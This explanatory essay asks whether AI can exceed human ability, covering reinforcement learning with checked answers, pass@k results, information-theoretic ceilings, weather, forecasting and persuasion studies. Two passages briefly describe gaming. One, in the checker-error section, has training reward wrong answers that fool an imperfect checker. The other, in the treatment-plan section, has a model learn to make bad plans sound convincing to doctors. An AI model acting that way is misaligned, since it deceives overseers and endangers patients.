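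When the model could write down the intermediate answer first, it got over 60% right. Abreu and colleagues explain that writing down this answer turns generalisation into selection, because some expert knew the answer to each step. The improvement also fits Christiano's suggestion that models gain a lot from reasoning in steps.

Amodei's hope that machines will connect scattered knowledge in biology depends on this kind of combination. The experiment shows that imitation can produce it, but that a model may learn both facts and still fail to connect them. Real biology would be harder, because the simulated experts in this test wrote no false facts and every question specified which two links to follow. A biologist usually has to work out which facts are worth combining.

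### Can an imitator discover something new?

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their three routes do not cover discovering new skills. Two experiments from 2026 suggest how far a model can go beyond its examples.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models (2026)* describes chess models trained only on games without checks, which are attacks on the king that a player must answer. At the first check in a new game, these models ranked the player's chosen reply above all other legal replies in 65% to 68% of cases, compared with 68% to 71% for models with ordinary training. Most of their skill at choosing a good reply had therefore carried over from other positions. However, the models had not worked out the rule that a check must be answered. A little training on positions with checks moved a third of the probability away from moves that ignored the check.

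In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) came closer to studying discovery by testing whether language models about the size of GPT-2 could arrive at the concept of zero from arithmetic that did not include it. None could unaided, even after training on ordinary text. They improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and earlier training on language roughly halved the number they needed.

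Models of that size are tiny by current standards, so the failure is weak evidence about the largest ones. Zero is also a demanding test, since people did arithmetic for many centuries before they treated zero as a number.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule out that an imitator could make discoveries. When text records what actually happened, as in Cunningham's astronomical observations, a model gets feedback from the world and could in principle find a pattern the observers missed. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, it can't test its own ideas during pre-training.

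## Can reinforcement learning take a model past what people have shown it?

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, which let it test strategies. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games. In 2017, after three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, the year before.

The program's network started with random parameters. For any position, it gave each move a probability and estimated who would win. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, and this search usually found a better move than the network did alone. Training then adjusted the network to give higher probabilities to the moves the search had found and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle ran for 4.9 million games.

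Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. The program had the rules, so it could compute exactly how any move would change the board. Games took so little computing that it played about 19 a second. The rules also determine who wins, so the program could never earn a reward for a position that only looked good.

### Experience instead of human data

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI in general should learn more like this. They describe language models as products of an era of human data, and predict that a new generation of AI agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from experience. They would base rewards on measurements of the world, such as exam results or a user's heart rate, because a human judge can't reward a good strategy if she doesn't recognise that it's good.

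The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* traces the idea to "the bitter lesson", Sutton's 2019 essay. He argued that the biggest advances in AI had come from machines with a lot of computation and little built-in knowledge, not from human insight.

Sutton made a more specific complaint about language models in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said they have no goal, because predicting the next token doesn't change what happens in the world. He also said they lack a ground truth, because their training shows them what a person wrote next but not whether it was right to say. In his lecture slides, Sutton defines goals in terms of reward, which an agent receives through its own experience.

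Patel replied that learning from text can supply the starting point for learning from experience. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to think that language models need that starting point. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens. A model with random parameters would write gibberish and almost never earn a reward, so it needs pre-training to make sensible attempts, some of which succeed.

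Yue and colleagues also see a drawback in starting from human text. The model mostly tries things that resemble that text, and its few unusual attempts are likely to be nonsense, so training may keep it close to where it began.

Sutton's complaint fits base models better than models that have gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That training has a goal, which is to get the answer right, and an automatic check that provides a ground truth.

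### How a model learns from checked answers

Developers start with a trained model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. In programming, it runs the model's code on test cases. In a widely used method called GRPO, each round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, choosing tokens at random according to its probabilities.
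2. The checker gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0.
3. The training program works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group: advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

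If two answers out of eight are correct, the group's average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The developers need to know the final answer, but they don't have to show the model how to reach it. If the model happens to reach that answer by a method no person has used, training reinforces the method just as it would a familiar one.

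If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that such a problem teaches the model nothing about which attempt was more promising. The same happens if all eight are right. If the model has an independent chance *p* of solving the problem on each attempt, the chance that a group of G answers includes both successes and failures is

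1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of eight attempts has about a 99% chance of giving a useful signal when *p* is one half, and about an 8% chance when *p* is 1%. When *p* is one in a million, the model would need about 125,000 groups, on average, to get one useful signal. It might still learn to solve such a problem by practising on other problems that require some of the same skills.

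### Counting more than one attempt

Researchers who want to know whether training has added an ability, or only made an existing one more reliable, usually measure pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once in 256 attempts about 92% of the time, compared with about 0.03% for a model with a one-in-a-million chance. Both models would nearly always fail a test that allowed one attempt.

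Pass@k for a set of problems is an average over all of them, so training can raise a model's score with one attempt but lower its score with many. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. It scores 5% with one attempt and almost 100% with 256. Training then raises its chance on the first problem to 90% but lowers its chance on the second to zero. The trained model scores 45% with one attempt, but no number of attempts can raise its score above 50%.

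Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal repeatedly. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem in mathematics. The trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given many. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. Tests of programming and of reasoning about images gave similar results.

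In another experiment, Yue and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter model during training. These are its scores on the problems it was practising on:

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

The model's score with one attempt rose from 10.2% to 28.3% on similar problems it had not practised, but its score when allowed 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

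The trained models also solved few problems that their base models had missed. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, one base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In a sample of programming problems, another trained model solved one that its base model had missed but failed on four that the base model had solved.

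A model with hundreds of attempts might sometimes reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass all its tests.

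*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a smaller test of the same question, using 29 GSM8K problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token but got right after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts. However, its average chance of success on a single attempt was already 23.5%, so these problems were not far beyond its ability.

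### Does longer training add new abilities?

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that it would. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for an unusually long time, using several techniques to keep its answers from becoming too uniform. They concluded that the training had expanded what the model could solve, especially in areas where the base model had been weak.

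In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing the ProRL models with their starting model question by question. They allowed between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts, depending on the test. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. The later ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which partly supports ProRL's claim.

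The results varied by task. On a hard task about colouring the points of a network, ProRL raised the success rate with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both ProRL and the starting model solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other tasks, ProRL still led at the highest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues plotted.

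Some of the 48 gains and 175 losses may be luck, since a model that succeeds once in several thousand attempts could easily fail if tested again. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance suggests that training made some solutions harder to find. Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains overall in all eight trained models they compared.

Further training does not have to cause these losses. Wu and colleagues trained one copy of another model by reinforcement learning and a second copy to imitate worked solutions to the same problems. On Minerva, the reinforcement learning copy solved more problems with one attempt (41% against 36%), but the imitation copy solved more within 256 attempts (67% against 55%).

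### Better steps and longer solutions

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offer a reason to expect new abilities from reinforcement learning. If each of five steps in a solution has an independent 30% chance of being right, the whole solution has a chance of

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%

If practice raises the model's success rate on each of the five steps to 70%, its chance of completing all five becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The model has only become better at steps it could already do, but it now sometimes finishes a problem it almost never finished before.

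Wang and colleagues tested this on invented puzzles that could not have appeared in the models' training text. One type used coded instructions for moving forwards and backwards, and others resembled a cipher machine, knitting patterns and a Rubik's Cube. They trained the models on 12,800 single-step puzzles, then tested them on 800 puzzles with two to five steps. Of the puzzles that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before this training, 22.6% became solvable, which they defined as a success rate of at least 12.5%. The average success rate on the newly solvable puzzles was about 60%.

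This shows that practice on simple problems can help with harder ones that gave the model no reward before. It's less clear that the model lacked the ability before the practice. In the five-step example, a model with a 0.24% chance of success on each attempt would fail 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, but would have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Wang and colleagues would probably count the ability as new, while someone allowing as many attempts as Wu and colleagues did would probably find that the model already had it. The two sides disagree partly because they use different cut-offs.

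The claim that a base model can already solve a problem means very little without some cut-off for how likely it is to do so. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so it could in principle write any text. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could also have played a brilliant game by accident, but nobody would say that it already knew how to play. If such a game required 100 good moves and only one move in 250 was good enough each time, the chance would be about one in 10²⁴⁰.

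Training also made some of the models in Wang and colleagues' experiment worse at steps they had mastered. The Llama and Gemma models lost more of these skills than the Qwen models. Because the method maximises the average reward, a model can improve overall while losing some abilities.

### Help from a teacher

A model gets no learning signal from problems it always fails, and Cai and colleagues tried to get around this. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those at the edge of its ability. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems. The researchers trained the student model on those solutions, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole process three times.

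They did this with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. On average, the share of problems the trained models solved within 256 attempts was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that share by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had left unsolved, and failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

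It is hard to say how much reinforcement learning contributed, because Cai and colleagues did not report results for a student that saw the teacher's solutions but had no reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions can outperform its base model even when both get many attempts. There were very few solutions, so reinforcement learning probably did help the student apply what it learned from them to other problems. But the solutions came from outside the student, and the world's best model has no better teacher to learn from.

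One of the base models, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, also did much worse in these tests than DeepSeek had reported. It solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts, while DeepSeek reported a score of about 86%. Something in Cai and colleagues' set-up, perhaps a limit on answer length, must have held it back, so some of the improvement may come from learning to answer under those conditions.

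### A few decisions that matter

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looked at where in an answer the improvement from reinforcement learning comes from. It used 120 AIME problems and a 4-billion-parameter model whose success rate had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% with this training.

They then let the base model write the answers, but wherever its most likely next token differed from the trained model's, they inserted the trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions, yet it raised the success rate to 18.4%, achieving about 90% of the full improvement. The average answer also became almost twice as long, because each inserted token affected everything the base model wrote after it.

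The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way produced 35% of the improvement. The trained model also wrote "Wait" much more often, usually before checking its work. But when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers according to a fixed rule, its success rate fell to 4.5%. The trained model had evidently learned something about when to stop and check.

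With 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model solved almost the same share of problems, 61.6% and 61.4%. The combination solved 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the trained model but not over the base model. It also used more compute than either model alone, because it had to run both at every step.

These studies suggest that reinforcement learning mostly helps small models make better choices when using skills they already have. Better choices can let a model reach a long solution for the first time, so this training does seem able to produce something new. But current methods don't seem to discover new ways of reasoning as freely as AlphaGo Zero discovered new ways to play Go.

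### Do these results apply to the largest models?

The models in these experiments had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, and most were trained only briefly. Wang and colleagues used just 100 steps. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* gives one reason for caution about short runs. Early in training, its model mainly learned to present answers in the required format, while its reasoning improved more slowly. Another 2,000 steps of training after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30% to 41%.

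In Wu and colleagues' tests, the two models with 14 billion parameters lost fewer solutions than the ProRL models. Each lost 23 questions, while one gained 8 and the other gained 16. These models had different starting points and training methods, so size may not be why they lost fewer.

Leading developers also train agents that can run programs, read error messages and try again. Yue and colleagues suggest that such repeated interaction might help models go beyond what they learned from text, but their experiments graded only each model's finished answers. An agent that runs an experiment can learn a fact that was in neither its training text nor its first attempt.

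To settle this for a leading system, someone would have to give its base model and its final version thousands of attempts at the same problems. Outsiders usually can't do this because developers don't release the base models. GPT-6 Astra's rapid progress on ARC Prize's games shows that training can greatly improve a leading model, but it doesn't show how much of that ability the base model already had.

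Even if reinforcement learning never took a model beyond what its base model can do, the model might still go past what people have done. Suppose that once in 10,000 attempts, a base model finds a proof that no mathematician has found, and a program can verify it. Training could make the model find such proofs regularly, without anyone having shown it how. Whether leading systems have produced such mathematical results is a separate question from whether their base models could have found them by chance.

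### What if nobody can check the answer?

All of this depends on a reliable check, and mathematics can provide an unusually good one. According to *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025), Silver and Sutton's work builds on DeepMind's AlphaProof project. AlphaProof writes proofs in a formal language so that a program can verify every step. A program that checks only the final number is weaker, because it also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result.

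A checker's small errors matter most on the hardest problems. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and the checker accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. In a million attempts, the checker will accept about 100 correct answers and 10,000 wrong ones. About 99% of the rewards go to wrong answers, so training mostly teaches the model to give wrong answers that the checker accepts.

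A study by Shao and colleagues, mentioned by Wu and colleagues, suggests that models can improve even when the rewards are noisy or unrelated to the right answer. If a model improves without learning which answers are right, training has probably brought out habits it already had. Meaningless rewards could not guide it to discoveries beyond those habits, so the result does not show that accurate checks are unnecessary.

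In many fields, a person has to judge the answer. A model can learn from those judgements to do better than people, as the model trained on ratings of summaries did. But if doctors rate a model's treatment plans by how convincing they look, training does not reward the model for proposing a better treatment that the doctors would mistakenly reject. The model may also learn to make a bad plan sound convincing.

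Measuring what happens to the patients would avoid this, but it takes far longer than a game of Go. If a treatment takes five years to show its effect, a system can't try millions of treatments one after another. A simulation would be faster, but the model could then learn only what works in the simulation. A quick measurement can also mislead. A system that was rewarded for lowering people's resting heart rate might recommend a drug that slows the heart without making anyone fitter.

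Developers can also hope that skills learned on checkable problems carry over to other problems, as Amodei believes they already do. The rejected papers written by Kirgis and colleagues' research agents suggest that these skills had only partly carried over by mid-2026.

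## Why would the ceiling depend on the domain?

Slow feedback is only one way medicine differs from Go. Such differences matter for Amodei's guess on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AI has a lot of room to exceed people in biology but perhaps little in speech recognition, materials or human conflict.

### What more intelligence can buy

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much being smarter would help with a task, and how soon. He illustrates the idea with an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that can keep these returns low: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the intrinsic complexity of the subject, constraints from people, and the laws of physics.

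His example of intrinsic complexity is the three-body problem, which involves predicting the paths of three objects, such as stars, that attract one another by gravity. Tiny errors in the starting positions grow so quickly that, in general, even an enormously powerful AI could predict the paths only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.

Biology has several of these problems. Experiments are slow, and the chemistry of metabolism is so interconnected that researchers struggle to isolate the effect of any one part. Data is plentiful, but much of it is ambiguous. Amodei once collected large amounts of data on proteins, but the data didn't show what type of cell each protein came from or where in the cell it had been.

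He is still optimistic because he imagines a system that designs and directs new experiments as well as analysing old results. He estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. He thinks many more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more.

Amodei's evidence is that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill. Many discoveries also seem to have come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. And many successful projects were small and looked unpromising.

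This is evidence that talent matters, but weaker evidence than Amodei suggests. A scientist who makes one major discovery gets more money and better colleagues, which help with the next one. Gene editing may have had to wait for other tools, such as cheap DNA sequencing. We also hear about the unpromising projects that succeeded but rarely about the ones that failed. The tenfold figure is an experienced biologist's guess.

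Amodei expects less from AI in running an economy, which he suspects is a bit like a chaotic system that people have to manage mostly through decentralised decisions. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson objected that companies such as Walmart and Uber may already understand their customers better than any decentralised process could, but neither he nor Amodei offers a measurement.

### A formula for the limit

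Majumdar's reliability ceiling makes part of this precise. Let X be the input that a system receives and Y the right output. H(Y) is the entropy of Y, which measures how uncertain we are about the output before we see the input. I(X;Y), the mutual information, is how much of that uncertainty the input removes on average. The reliability ceiling is the share removed:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

If R* is 0, the input is useless. If it is 1, the input settles the answer.

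Suppose a bank wants to predict which borrowers will repay their loans. Everything it can observe sorts them into two groups of equal size. In one group 70% repay, and in the other 30% do. The bank can do no better than predict that everyone in the first group will repay and nobody in the second will, which makes it right 70% of the time. Before the bank knows a borrower's group, its uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards it is

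−0.7 × log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

so R* is about 0.12. A loan officer who is right 68% of the time already has 18 of the 20 percentage points that anyone could gain over tossing a coin. The most intelligent system imaginable would beat her by two points.

R* differs from accuracy. If 70% of borrowers repaid and the bank's information did not help predict which ones, the bank could still be right 70% of the time by always predicting repayment, but R* would be 0.

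The proof uses the fact that processing can't add information. No software can recover more about a number plate from a blurred photograph than the photograph contains. Call the model's answer Ŷ. The model sees nothing about the case except X, so once we know X, its answer tells us nothing further about Y. That gives

I(X;Y) = I(Ŷ;Y) + I(X;Y | Ŷ)

The last term is the information the input still adds about Y once we have the model's answer. It can't be negative, so the answer can't carry more information about Y than the input does. The argument doesn't depend on the model's size or design, but the input has to include anything the model retained from training about the particular case.

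Majumdar divides the gap between R* and 1 into a part that more information would close and a part that comes from subjective judgement. This gives three kinds of task. A task is fully verifiable if the input determines the answer, as in arithmetic or formal proof. It is ideally verifiable if further information would determine the answer, as when a doctor can order more tests. It is unverifiable if the right answer depends on taste or opinion, as in creative writing.

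In the bank's case, more information could raise the ceiling considerably. If employment records split the borrowers into one group in which 90% repay and another in which 10% do, the best possible accuracy rises to 90% and R* to about 0.53. The loan officer's unchanged accuracy of 68% would then be far below the ceiling.

This classification has no obvious place for pure chance. No further information would let us predict exactly when a radioactive atom will decay, and the timing doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The formula also leaves out how hard an answer is to work out. A very long number completely determines its prime factors, so R* is 1, but finding them may be infeasible, as in Yudkowsky's example. Majumdar acknowledges in an appendix that a fully determined answer may be intractable to compute.

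A bigger practical problem is that nobody can observe R* directly. If the loan officer is right 68% of the time, the bank can't tell from that whether the ceiling is 70% or 95%. Majumdar looks for indirect evidence in public benchmarks by checking where the scores of the five best models bunch together. In mathematics, the scores that bunch are nearly perfect, while on most writing tests they bunch well below the maximum. This fits the theory, but the models might share a weakness, or the graders might be at fault.

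### Where the limits come from

Between them, Amodei's list and Majumdar's formula suggest at least six sources of a ceiling:

| Source | Example | What could raise the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Static on a recording | A cleaner recording, but nothing if the outcome itself is random |
| Missing information | A diagnosis from incomplete notes | More tests |
| Chaos | The weather next month | More precise measurements, with shrinking gains |
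| Computational hardness | The factors of a very long number | Faster computers or a better method |
| Slow experiments | A drug's effect after five years | A quicker experiment that gives the same answer |
| Human judgement | Whether a poem is good | Knowing whose taste counts, up to a point |

Greater intelligence helps directly when a problem is computationally hard, because a more intelligent system may find a better method. When the obstacle is missing information or slow experiments, intelligence helps mainly if the system can decide what to measure next. Amodei's virtual biologist could therefore have a much higher ceiling than a program that only analyses the data it receives, such as the bank's model, which has only the same file as the loan officer.

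### Speech

Researchers measure transcription errors by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2016, Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that professional transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% on a standard set of telephone conversations between strangers, while their system had a rate of 5.8%. On calls between friends and relatives, the rates were 11.3% for the transcribers and 11.0% for the system.

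In 2017, Saon and colleagues at IBM had transcribers work more carefully on the same recordings, and the best of them reached error rates of 5.1% on the first set and 6.8% on the second. The earlier transcribers had missed a good deal that a more careful listener could hear in the calls between friends and relatives, so matching their error rate on those calls did not mean reaching the limit of what could be heard.

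Amodei's point that the recording limits any listener still seems right for speech transcription. Once a system gets about 95% of words right, it has little room to improve, and some of the remaining words are too mumbled for anyone to recover. It also becomes hard to tell whether a system or a person is better, because researchers score both against another person's transcript, which has its own mistakes.

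Even so, the ceiling applies to one recording at a time. No person can transcribe a hundred languages nearly as well as a native speaker of each, but a system could do so without beating the best listener in any of them.

### How children's lives turn out

The Fragile Families study followed several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik and colleagues (2020) used its data to run a contest. They gave research teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could see these outcomes for half of the 4,242 families and had to predict them for the rest.

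The 160 teams that submitted valid predictions used many methods, including modern machine learning. Salganik and colleagues scored them by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for every family and 1 for perfect predictions. (It is unrelated to Majumdar's R*.) The best score was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. The winning entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

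The teams had about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, so the data could easily have contained patterns that were too weak to detect in a sample that size. Data on ten million families might support much better predictions from the same variables, so the contest doesn't establish that lives are unpredictable. It also doesn't show how well a teacher or relative who knew the child would have done, because it compared statistical models with one another.

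Some of the difficulty probably comes from the lives themselves. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and concluded that we should expect many such outcomes to remain unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. Surveys leave out a lot of what matters in a family. Asking more questions would help with that, but a survey taken when a child is nine can't record an accident at twelve.

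### Weather

Chaos sets the best-known limit on prediction. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until they spoil the forecast. If errors double every *d* days, a forecast stays useful for

T = *d* × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)

If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about ten days. But someone who could keep improving the measurements could forecast as far ahead as they liked.

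The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that weather forecasts are harder to extend, because smaller errors grow faster. An error in a gust of wind spreads quickly to a storm, and then more slowly to the weather of a continent. If one improvement in measurement extended a forecast by four days, the next by two, the next by one, and so on, no number of improvements would add more than eight days in total. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, and it is the main reason many of them accept a limit of about two weeks on forecasts.

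Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, point out that AI weather models trained on about 40 years of records now outperform the best physics-based ones on many measures. Lorenz and others had doubted that a program could forecast well just by learning from past weather, and by one estimate it would need 10³⁰ years of records.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit itself. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind that predicts the weather in six-hour steps. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting map of the atmosphere to reduce the error. The adjustments were about as large as the errors such maps normally contain.

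The error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim used 32 days of later weather to make the adjustments. These forecasts were about as accurate on day 15 as ordinary ones on day 5, and still had some skill on day 33.

Nobody can forecast this way, because the method requires data on the weather it is predicting. Vonich and Hakim claim only that some starting maps let a model follow the real atmosphere for a month, and they have no way to find one in time to make a useful forecast. They argue that if small errors always ruined a forecast within two weeks, no such map should exist.

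Two things make it less likely that the adjusted maps store the answer in disguised form. Each starting point contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it has to reproduce, and the adjustments make physical sense. On average, they strengthen the circulation of air between the tropics and subtropics, which other evidence suggests is too weak in the original maps.

The adjustments may also compensate for GraphCast's own faults. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted maps to Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei with a different design. At four days, the error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some individual forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather can't use all the information in the maps, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

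Hassanzadeh and colleagues give another reason for caution, which is that AI weather models don't show the real butterfly effect. The researchers trace this to the training data, which leave out small, fast-changing features such as individual gusts. The models learn how those features usually affect larger ones, but not how quickly errors spread from them.

They demonstrated this with a simplified atmosphere of 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A model trained on all the variables at very short intervals reproduced the rapid growth of small errors. But its forecasts of the slow variables had about seven times the error of forecasts from a model trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals. Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. Its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps, and small errors also grew much faster with the one-hour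 steps.

These results don't contradict Majumdar's theorem, which implies that extra information can never lower the ceiling. The theorem is about the best possible predictor, and a real model can do worse when it has more information to process. Leaving out the gusts seems to have helped the models get closer to the ceiling for large-scale weather.

The two groups explain the missing butterfly effect differently. Vonich and Hakim think it may be a sign that small errors affect large-scale weather only weakly, which would make the real atmosphere more predictable than meteorologists thought. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute it to what the data omit, which would leave open how the real atmosphere behaves. Forecasts made in advance that repeatedly stayed accurate for three weeks would be much stronger evidence for Vonich and Hakim's explanation than hindcasts are.

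Current AI weather models can also fail for reasons unrelated to the atmosphere. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine of them for a simulated year in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* and found that some became numerically unstable, some drifted and some failed to follow the seasons. So a bad forecast for the third week doesn't show that a good one is impossible.

### Forecasting world events

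Elections, wars and prices are hard to predict because people hide their plans and chance plays a part. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' forecasts of political and economic events were on average little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Since the rules did better, the experts' accuracy was not the ceiling for predicting these events.

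Starting in 2011, Tetlock and his colleagues took part in a large forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence agency. They found a small group of volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, who stayed well ahead of other participants year after year. Most had no special access to information. Many of the tournament's questions covered months, while those in the book often covered years, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. But the tournament did show that ordinary forecasters had been predicting much less accurately than public information allows.

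In 2026, an AI system won a Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament in which AI systems compete with people. The result is striking because forecasting has so few clear patterns to learn, but a ranking can't show how much better than the winner a forecaster could be.

The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, shows why this is hard to measure. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% has an expected score of 0.21, the best possible, and one who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. That difference is tiny compared with the effect of luck, since the first forecaster will score either 0.09 or 0.49 on the question. Reliably telling two good forecasters apart takes hundreds of questions, so a single win could be largely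 due to chance.

A tournament winner also passes Cunningham's strong test by beating every individual entrant, but may not beat the average of their forecasts. The ceiling depends on how far ahead the forecast event is. A day before an election, polls may leave almost no doubt about the result, while ten years before it nobody knows who the candidates will be.

### Persuasion

Amodei doubted that AI could become much better than people at dealing with human conflict. Nobody has measured this directly, but persuasion draws on some of the same skills, and people practise it all their lives. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with several groups of people in live text conversations about British policy (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control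 group chatted about something unrelated.

Randomly chosen people shifted opinion by 4.7 points more than the control conversations did. The best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament shifted it by 7.2 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and doing about eight hours of paid research. AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points.

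Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters train against the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have said at any point. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well.

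A study of people alone would have put the ceiling at about 10 points, since the most persuasive of the 275 people had an estimated effect of 9.9. The unrestricted AI averaged 13.9, so the apparent ceiling came partly from how fast people can type. When limited to short, slow messages, the AI tied with experts, which suggests that experts may already be near the limit for such messages. But the researchers had told the AI to persuade by giving information, which is harder to do in few words, and a different strategy might suit short messages better.

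*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments by Hackenburg's group, in which how rich a reply was in facts affected persuasion more than the size of the model did. If that holds, larger models won't automatically be much more persuasive, particularly because readers can absorb only a limited number of facts.

The AI also had an advantage in raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. But the fundraisers were working by text with strangers, and might do better face to face.

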